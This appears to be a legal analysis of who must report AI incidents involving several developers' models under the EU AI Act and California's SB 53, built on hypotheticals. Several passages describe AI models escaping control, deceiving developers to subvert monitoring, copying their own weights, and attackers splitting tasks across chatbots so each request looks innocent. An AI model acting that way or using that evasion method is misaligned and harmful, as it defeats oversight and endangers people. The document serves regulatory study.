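# Who reports an AI incident that involves several developers' models under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

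## What must be reported, and what is an incident with several developers' models?

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require AI developers to tell a public authority when their technology contributes to certain kinds of serious harm or failure. The EU Act is a general law on AI products that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers only developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, though New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in 2027.

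Both laws make each developer separately responsible for reporting incidents with its own models. But many AI products contain models from more than one developer, and models from different developers now act on one another's output. When models combined in these ways cause harm, it is not obvious whether every developer must report it, only one, or none.

### Who does what in an AI product

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a large set of numerical weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The company that trains it is the model developer. Usually another company, the downstream provider, adds instructions, a database and an interface, and sells the result as an AI system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer that uses the tool for its own hiring is the deployer. The recruiter who operates the tool is the user, and the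 applicants it ranks may never learn that it exists.

The EU AI Act uses the word "provider" for both the model developer and the downstream provider. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity", so someone who consults a chatbot at home is a user, not a deployer. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and sells ChatGPT, so it is the provider of both a model and a system.

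SB 53 is simpler because it places the reporting duty on the frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and modification. Downstream providers and deployers have no reporting duty under the law, but they can report an incident through the channel open to any member of the public.

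### Three duties and their dates

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, of the country where the incident occurred (European Commission, *Article 73*, consolidated text). According to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about any critical safety incident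 that pertains to its own frontier models.

"High-risk" covers systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that are, or are safety parts of, certain regulated products, such as lifts. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's narrower list has four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that comes about, loss of control that results in harm, and a model evading its developer's safeguards. The ordinary deadline under both Article 73 and SB 53 is 15 days. Article 73 shortens it to 10 days for a death and two days for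 a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 shortens it to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SB 53's reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gave that date shortly before the governor signed the bill.

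The start date of Article 73 is less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products. But Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read on its own, it already applies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* treats it as already applying to most of the product-linked systems.

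Two other provisions support the opposite reading. The test for whether a system counts as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. And under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, including every one now on sale, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. The better reading is probably that Article 73 formally applies but covers almost no systems until December 2027. Official guidance has not settled the point. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, had not published the final version by the summer of 2026. It did issue a reporting template for systemic-risk models in November 2025.

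If that reading is right, only the duties on developers of the largest models apply in practice at the end of 2026. A downstream provider that connects three companies' models in one product knows best how they fit together, but neither law in practice requires it to report unless it also develops one of the largest models.

The Omnibus also changed where Article 73 reports will go. Under the new Article 75(1a), the report goes to the AI Office if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model inside it. The exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. Suppose an employer uses two hiring tools, one that a model developer built on its own model and one that a competitor built on a model bought from another company. If the tools together unlawfully excluded a group of applicants, the model developer would report to the AI Office and the competitor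 to a national authority.

Mengesha and colleagues object that EU incident reports reach different bodies with no mandate to consolidate them. This slightly overstates how scattered the reports are, since Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately. But they are right about the missing mandate, because neither article requires anyone at the Commission to identify reports that describe the same event.

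### Four ways to involve several developers' models

A multi-provider incident is one event to which models from two or more developers contributed. Such incidents take at least four forms, which differ mostly in what connects the models and who can see the connection.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an AI agent as a language model inside software that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with the available tools and observes the result. A pharmacy's ordering agent might run on one developer's model and a wholesaler's sales agent on another's. If the sales agent sends a low-stock warning, the ordering agent may respond with a larger order, which sets off another warning. Within an hour, one pharmacy could reserve most of the region's insulin and leave patients elsewhere without any, although no step looks absurd in either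 agent's own log. Reid and colleagues warn of failures of this type "that no single organisation's controls can reach". They sort deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation runs them all, several organisations follow agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Any of these settings can involve several developers' models, because even a single organisation can buy its models from different companies, though it would then hold the whole record.

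A pipeline is a chain in which the output of one step is the input of the next. A doctor's surgery might use one company's model to transcribe phone calls, another's to summarise them and a third's to sort callers by urgency. A caller says "I'm not breathing well". The transcription drops the word "not", the summary records normal breathing, and the sorting model puts the caller at the back of the queue. The company that runs the pipeline can trace the error if it kept the intermediate texts. Each developer's model handled one step, and two of the three correctly processed the text they received. The legal tests depend on questions such as whether those two models "contributed".

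A merged model combines several developers' work in one set of weights. Suppose a small firm downloads two developers' models that share a design, one tuned for medical questions and the other for Portuguese, averages their weights and offers the result to clinics in Lisbon. The merged model then recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. Only that model was running, and neither original developer had ever run it. The fault may not exist in either original model, so testing them separately could fail to reveal it.

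In the last case, the models need no technical link to each other. A man at home asks one company's chatbot to explain a blood test, pastes the answer into a second company's chatbot to get a dose for a supplement, and asks a third company's chatbot whether the symptoms that follow are harmless. He ends up in hospital. Because his use is private, there is no deployer, and only he has seen all three conversations. A criminal can deliberately split a task in the same way, so that each developer receives a request that looks innocent.

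These cases can overlap. A pipeline can contain a merged model, and an agent can be one step in a pipeline.

### All, one or none

Each of the three duties concerns a developer's own model or system. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the purpose of Article 55, refers to a case where the development or use of "the model causes a serious incident". The duty in Article 73 depends on a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and the provider's system. Under SB 53, the incident must pertain to the developer's models, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, as Mayer Brown reports. Neither EU article names a lead reporter for a shared incident or excuses one provider because another has already reported.

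So each developer decides separately, with only partial information, whether it must report the incident for its own model. All, some or none of them may report. A developer might stay silent because the law does not cover its model, because it judges that its model played too small a part, or because it never learned of the event.

If a regulator counts incidents by the reports it receives, its count depends on which of the three results occurs. Suppose that 100 serious events happen in each of two years. Ten of them involve three developers each in the first year, and forty do in the second. Every other event involves one developer, which reports it. If all the developers involved report each shared event, the regulator receives 120 reports in the first year and 180 in the second, a 50% rise. If exactly one developer reports each shared event, it receives 100 in both years. If nobody reports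 the shared events, the number falls from 90 to 60.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts mix up how readily people report, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They prefer trends to absolute numbers because nobody can measure the first of these well, and a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. But the number of reports per event will change if agents from different developers interact more each year. A regulator could then see a trend that comes entirely from how developers share, or fail to share, the task of reporting.

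Counting entries can also understate the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 12 full matches for 2025. They estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A regulator therefore needs to know what each entry represents before adding entries up.

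Once a provider reports an incident under Article 73, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could obscure the causes. If only one of two providers reports, these steps begin only for that provider's system. The other may routinely update its own system and erase the evidence of how the two interacted. The company that reported will also look worse in any comparison between developers, although reporting serves the law's purpose. If neither reports, the authority may learn of the event from a newspaper or not at all, and its records will look as if no incident had occurred.

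If every developer reports, the authority has the material to reconstruct what happened, provided it notices that the reports describe the same incident. California's form gives it little help with this. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53 requires four items: the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can mention another company's model in the description but isn't required to. From 1 January 2027, OES must publish yearly reports with anonymised and aggregated information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OES staff could spot duplicates by comparing dates and descriptions, but readers couldn't do so from the published totals alone.

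## Who must report under the EU AI Act?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers models and Article 73 covers finished products, so they differ on who must report a shared incident. Article 55 is most naturally read as requiring every provider of a systemic-risk model to report a serious incident that its model helped cause, whoever else was involved. Under Article 73, the provider of the high-risk system must report, even if the system contains several other companies' models.

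### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm to life or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify.

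The draft covers only Article 73, and it sets some of the thresholds that the Act leaves open. An injury that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot recover essential records, so a two-hour power cut with no lasting damage would probably not count. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and large-scale. Two companies' hiring tools might each exclude too few applicants to reach that last threshold, although together they exclude many, and the draft has no rule on whether to add their effects together.

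The definition refers to an AI system, but Article 55 binds the provider of a model. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in the draft and refers model providers to its own guidelines on general-purpose models and to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can use to show that they meet the Act's duties.

As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires the provider to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without specifying whose model was involved. Read literally, this would oblige a provider to report incidents in which its own model played no part. Recital 115, in the European Commission's text, narrows this to incidents that the provider's own model "causes".

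The binding definition in Article 3(49) includes indirect causes, and the recital, which only explains the law, does not mention a main or sole cause. Both points count against a provider who argues that a model "causes" an incident only if it was the main cause. Under that reading, at most one provider would report a shared incident, and nobody would if the models contributed equally.

### The trigger and the deadlines

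The Code sets out how companies can carry out the duty in Article 55. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code accepts Commitment 9, on serious incidents. It must report if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a listed harm, or if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof.

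The time limits are close to those in Article 73, as this comparison shows.

| | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Commitment 9 (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
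| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Time runs from | The day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the serious incident | The day the provider learns that its model was involved |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights, and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Act's list of four harms covers these events only if they lead to one of those harms. A signatory therefore promises to report some events that a company outside the Code could argue are not serious incidents. Such a company also has no fixed deadline in days, because the Act requires only that it report "without undue delay".

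Under the Code, each provider's deadline runs from its own discovery of the incident, so one incident can have several deadlines. Suppose that on 1 March criminals use two developers' models to break into a hospital's network. The first developer notices the criminals' account the same day, so its initial report is due by 6 March. The second developer finds out only when the police call on 20 March, so its initial report is due by 25 March. If the second developer never found out, it would have no deadline.

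The later stages also follow each provider's own timetable. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken its own corrective measures. In the hospital case, one developer could send its final report in April while the other was still investigating in the autumn. Until the second developer finished, the AI Office would have a complete account of only one model's part in the break-in.

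### Why each involved provider must report

Commitment 9 refers throughout to the signatory's own model and sets no minimum share of the blame for reporting. It mentions a model's share only where signatories promise resources that suit the severity of the incident and "the degree of involvement of their model". The drafters evidently expected some models to play a small part, and they allowed the providers of those models to devote fewer resources to tracking and reporting the incident, but did not excuse them from reporting it. The level of detail in the report also depends on the incident's severity, not on how much the model contributed.

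Like Article 55, Commitment 9 names no lead reporter and makes no exception for incidents that another provider has reported. It also does not let one provider report on another's behalf. It would be risky for a provider to rely on the argument that facts the AI Office already has are no longer "relevant information". One developer will rarely know what another has told the AI Office, and their reports would differ because each developer holds the records of its own model and knows best why its own safeguards failed.

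If two signatories' models both contributed to the hospital break-in, and both companies find out, both must report. The duty applies only to developers of models in the systemic-risk class, though. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If one of the two models were a small one that anybody can download, only the larger model's developer would have to report under Article 55. Small companies may also be exempt from some of the Code's reporting commitments.

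The same experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. If the Commission raises the threshold, more incidents involving several developers' models would be reported by only one provider. Leaving it unchanged would subject more providers to the duties, possibly including some that modify or merge other companies' models.

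### What the report contains

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine items of information. Seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on how the model was involved;
6. what the provider has done or plans to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

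Later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns that the provider has noticed, such as near misses. The analysis must describe the outputs that contributed to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Providers give this information to the best of their knowledge and note what they do not yet know.

None of the nine items requires a developer to say which other developers' models were involved, whether those developers know about the incident, or whether they have reported it. A report could still mention another company's model in the chain of events or as the source of an input. But a developer often sees only the text that reaches its model and cannot tell whether a person or another company's model wrote it.

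The list of information required after an incident has no item for the name of another model involved. This omission is odd, because the Code requires signatories to consider other models before anything goes wrong. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider when they assess a model. These include a tendency to collude with other AI models or systems, poor coordination or conflict with them, and interaction with them in general. Under the Code's glossary, "model" on its own means a systemic-risk model, but "AI model" includes smaller ones too. A signatory must therefore consider how its model might interact with AI models of any size.

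The Commission's reporting template of 4 November 2025 probably does not fill the gap. Its fields follow the information that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. If the fields cover only what the Code lists, a provider that knows another developer was involved would have to mention it in the description of events. According to act legal, the Commission also makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is particularly useful in a shared incident, where each provider would otherwise have a reason to wait for the other to report first.

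Under Measure 9.1, signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell downstream providers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting an incident to them or to the authorities. Another developer is also a third party, so in the hospital case the developer that found the criminals' account could use such a channel to warn the other, though the Code does not require it to. The AI Office can also question developers itself. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

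### When the product is a high-risk system

Article 73 probably covers almost no systems before December 2027, but it will then apply to many companies that Article 55 does not cover. If a small firm buys a developer's model and builds a hiring tool on it, the firm must report a serious incident with the tool to the national authority. The model's developer has no duty under Article 73, but if the model is in the systemic-risk class and contributed to the harm, the developer must report separately to the AI Office under Article 55, using a different form.

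A tool that contains three developers' models is still one system with one provider, so the additional models do not add reports under Article 73. The article requires several reports only when several high-risk systems contribute to the same incident, for example when an employer uses two companies' hiring tools together.

In the draft, the European Commission explains that Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission would allow 24 hours for this. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The draft does not require the deployer to inform the developer of the model inside the system. It also does not require an employer that uses two hiring tools to tell each provider about the other, although the employer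 may be the only one who knows that both tools were in use.

### Indirect causes in the draft guidance

The Commission proposes a familiar legal test for causation. An incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The link can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining ones. All four of the draft's examples of indirect causes involve only one AI system, whose output a person or organisation acts on.

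The test still works for two systems, but the result may depend on details that neither provider knows. Suppose an employer uses two hiring tools and interviews anyone whom at least one of them recommends, and both tools wrongly reject applicants from one ethnic group. If either tool had worked properly, the employer would have interviewed those applicants, so each tool's error is a cause of the harm and both providers must report.

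If the employer interviews only people whom both tools recommend, repairing one tool would have changed nothing, because the other would still have rejected the same applicants. On a strict reading, neither error caused the harm and neither provider must report, although the applicants lost the same interviews. Lawyers call this overdetermination, and courts in many countries relax the test for it. The draft contains no such exception. It does require providers to report likely causes as well as certain ones, but that helps when the facts are unclear, and here they may be clear.

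The Commission would also exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use of a system, or from unexpected user errors. The draft does not address unexpected input from another company's AI agent. A provider might argue that it could not have foreseen such input. This argument will become harder to make as agents from different companies interact more often, and it is already weak for a developer that has signed the Code, which lists interaction with other AI models as a source of risk.

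### Incidents that other laws already cover

According to the European Commission's text, Article 73(9) requires providers of systems for sensitive uses to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already gives them an equivalent reporting duty. Article 73(10) sets a similar limit for medical devices.

The Commission's draft applies the limit in Article 73(9) to all AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, gas and water supply, on the grounds that two EU directives already require its operators to report serious disruptions. But Article 73(9) refers to the duties of the AI system's provider. A software company that sells a forecasting tool to a grid operator may have no such duty, even if the operator does. The draft's position is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, which explains when a provider should also treat a disruption that its customer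 has reported under one of these directives as a serious incident under the AI Act.

The choice of reading matters when several companies' tools are involved. For example, two companies' tools might react to each other's forecasts and overload a grid, destroying equipment that takes months to replace. On the draft's broad reading, neither provider would have to report the blackout under Article 73. The grid operator would report it to its own regulator, but might describe it as an equipment failure without mentioning either tool. On the narrower reading, which is closer to the words of the Act, both providers would have two days to report. If one of the tools ran on a systemic-risk model whose developer had signed the Code, that developer would have two days from learning of its model's involvement on either reading.

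A final version of the guidance could settle such questions. Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The draft is unfinished in places. Its section on the Commission's role is one line about informing other authorities through an alert system, with no explanation of how the system would work or whether it would connect related reports.

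### When one company provides both the model and the system

When one company provides both an AI system and the model inside it, its Article 73 incident reports now usually go to the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus changed where these reports go, but not who must report. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office could already supervise such systems before the amendment, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 75 had no separate rule for incident reports. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most of these systems. The European Union gave greater coherence as one reason for the change.

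National authorities still supervise AI systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, some systems of police, border and financial bodies, and systems for the administration of justice. The AI Office also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, even if another company developed the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents the new reporting route as part of a wider move to centralise enforcement.

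The change simplifies reporting for a company that provides both a high-risk system and the systemic-risk model inside it. The company may still have to file separate reports under Articles 55 and 73, with time limits that start at different moments, but both reports now go to the AI Office.

When an incident involves competitors, the change can send their reports to different bodies. Suppose two hiring tools unlawfully exclude a group of applicants in Portugal. A developer in Ireland built one tool on its own model, and a competitor built the other on a model it bought. Under the original rules, both providers would have reported to the authority in Portugal, where the incident occurred. Now the Irish developer reports to the AI Office, which must forward the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, in this case Ireland. The Portuguese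 authority receives only the competitor's report.

Both accounts should still reach the Commission, because the Portuguese authority must notify it, but nobody there has a duty to connect them. If the Portuguese authority cannot get the information it needs about the model inside the competitor's tool, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also propose joint investigations of systems that pose a serious risk in two or more countries. Both powers are useful only once an authority suspects there is something to investigate.

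### Does the draft guidance assume a single system?

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance treats an incident as one failure of one system with one chain of cause and effect. They point out that harm can also come from the way systems react to each other, even if none of them fails. Their examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by responding to one another without any agreement between the sellers. They want the guidance to explicitly recognise interaction between systems and to cover harm that builds up over many events.

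This goes too far as a reading of the law. Under the Commission's test, an event can have more than one cause, and the words "directly or indirectly" easily cover a system whose output sets off a second system that does the damage. The draft does not restrict the duty to incidents involving only one AI system. A footnote quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". The Commission wants to align its approach with the OECD's wherever possible, so it could move this wording into the main text.

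The critics are right that there is a weakness, but it lies in the requirement that an AI system first have an incident or malfunction. "Directly or indirectly" describes only the path from that incident to a harm. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents both did what their providers had designed them to do, even though their orders and warnings fed each other until one pharmacy had reserved most of a region's insulin. If both were high-risk systems, each provider could honestly conclude that its own had not malfunctioned, and nobody would report. A broader view of causation would not help, because neither provider would see an incident whose effects it had to trace.

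The draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which could cover the agents' loop. Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose adding to the guidance that such behaviour can arise from interaction with other AI systems. This small addition would close most of the gap. A provider would then have to ask whether its system and the others had together behaved unexpectedly, as well as whether its own system had worked as designed.

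The addition would not make most of the critics' examples reportable. Two of their examples concern fuel pricing and share trading, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 does not apply to them whatever view the Commission takes of causation. Their article also cites a 2025 cyberattack in which a state-linked group divided its work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. That attack involved a general-purpose model, which falls under Article 55 and the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and the draft expressly excludes such models. The critics' example of cascading power cuts comes closest to being reportable, but the main obstacle is the Commission's broad reading of Article 73(9).

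The Act describes the Commission's guidance as a way "to facilitate compliance", and only the Act itself is legally binding, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues say the guidance is binding from August 2026. Providers are still likely to follow the Commission's examples when they decide what to report. If every example involves only one system, staff who review incidents may not think to look for a second.

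The article's criticism of how the draft treats outsiders is better founded. The draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no organised way to report an incident, whereas the Code at least requires signatories to tell third parties which reporting channels exist. Outside reports matter because, when every system has worked as its provider intended, the first person to notice a problem may be a pharmacist who sees that the region has run out of insulin.

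## Who must report under California's SB 53?

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident that pertains to one of its own models, so both developers may have to report an incident that involves two developers' models. Often neither will have to, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has been injured or that property losses have passed $1 billion, and the fourth covers only a model that deceives its own developer.

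Summaries of the law often loosen its wording, so the exact text matters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code governs reports. A wider one in the Labor Code applies to the whistleblower rules and includes theft of a model's weights that damages only property. A developer doesn't have to report such a theft unless it also meets the narrower definition.

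### Which developers have the duty

SB 53's duty to report incidents depends only on computing power, so even a start-up must report if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold, $500 million a year including affiliates, defines a "large frontier developer", which must also publish a safety framework. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as the only companies subject to the law, but it applied both thresholds, so its list is too narrow for incident reports.

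The start-up would face no civil penalty for failing to report, though, because SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. San Francisco Public Press reported that the original draft set the maximum at $10 million.

SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so an incident with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could require a report to the AI Office but not to OES. If attackers combine a frontier model with a smaller one from another company, only the frontier model's developer has a duty to report in California.

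### The duty and its deadlines

Section 22757.13, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but its ordinary meaning is wider than "caused by", and the Act requires courts to construe it liberally. No provision names a lead reporter or excuses a developer because a competitor has already reported.

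The 15-day deadline runs from discovery of "the critical safety incident", but it is unclear whether the developer must also know that its model was involved. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 March that an AI-assisted attack has killed dozens of people, and on 1 April a developer finds that its model wrote some of the code. On a literal reading, the developer's deadline was 16 March. A deadline of 16 April makes more sense, because the developer had no reason before April to think that the incident involved its model. The EU Code of Practice avoids this problem because its deadline runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement.

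A developer must disclose an imminent danger within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which need not be OES. One developer might call the FBI and another a county sheriff about the same attack, and neither has to mention the other. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the 24-hour disclosure replaces the report to OES. A court would probably require both, since OES could not otherwise review the most dangerous incidents.

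Reports on the same incident could also go to different governments. OES may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would then report to the federal government, while another developer involved in the incident could report to OES.

### The four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Who reports when two developers' models take part |
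|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | The developer of the model whose weights were affected, and arguably the developer of a model that carried out the intrusion |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Each developer whose model materially contributed |
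| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Each developer whose model was out of control, and arguably the developer of a model that it used |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Usually only the deceived developer |

The definitions refer to "a frontier model", not specifically to the reporting developer's model. A company therefore has to decide first whether a critical safety incident has happened, and then whether it pertains to one of its own models.

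Suppose thieves use an agent that runs on Anthropic's model to break into Meta's servers and copy the weights of an unreleased model. They remove the stolen model's safeguards and use it to disable hospital equipment, injuring a patient. Meta must report the incident. Anthropic probably must too, because an intrusion that its model carried out surely pertains to that model. Anthropic could argue that the incident consists of access to Meta's weights and so pertains only to Meta's model. That argument is weak, but no official interpretation rules it out.

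Meta would have to report the theft only if it resulted in injury or death. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required reports of thefts that could lead to safety risks, but San Francisco Public Press found that an amendment on 5 September narrowed the duty. Meta might never learn of such an injury, because thieves can run a copied model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they do with it.

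SB 53 does not define "loss of control" either. A loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. For example, a model might escape its developer's control and send false instructions to a warehouse robot that runs on another company's model. If the robot then breaks a worker's arm, the escaped model's developer must report. The other developer could argue that it need not report, because the robot's model followed its instructions and never escaped anybody's control. OES could reply that the warehouse had lost control of the robot's model.

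Neither developer in these cases can avoid reporting merely by arguing that its contribution was immaterial. Material contribution is a test in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the rules on stolen weights and loss of control don't use that definition. A developer would have to dispute that the event caused the injury or that the event pertained to its model.

### When a risk is catastrophic

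A catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to meet four conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. Something that a frontier developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident.
4. In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

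The casualty threshold is more than 50 people, and deaths and serious injuries most naturally count together. The same September amendment lowered the number from 100. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets can count towards the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in a company's share price cannot.

The last condition excludes many accidents between agents. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents left one pharmacy with most of a region's insulin. Even if 60 patients elsewhere fell seriously ill, neither developer would have to tell OES, because ordering medicine involves no weapon and is not a crime, and neither agent evaded anyone's control. The same would be true however many patients died. A developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen how the two agents would react to each other.

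The phrase "single incident" is also unclear, because SB 53 does not settle when one AI incident ends and another begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions. A gang might set two agents loose on hospital networks, one running on OpenAI's model and one on Google's, with each agent attacking different hospitals and seriously injuring 30 patients. If these attacks are two incidents, neither reaches the threshold. If they are one incident with 60 victims, each developer could still say that its model contributed to only 30 of the injuries, when the definition requires a contribution to more than 50. Each developer would probably also know only about its own 30.

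### How both developers can be bound, and both decline

The case for two reports is much stronger when both models contribute to the same injuries. Suppose a terrorist group gets expert-level help from one company's chatbot to make a chemical weapon and from another's to release it, and the attack seriously injures 80 people. Both developers must report, because SB 53 covers help with either "creation or release" and requires only a material contribution, which both models can make to the same attack.

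This test may also cover the cases of overdetermination that the European Commission's draft guidance would not. SB 53's test does not depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway, so both chatbots could have contributed materially even if each had given the group everything it needed.

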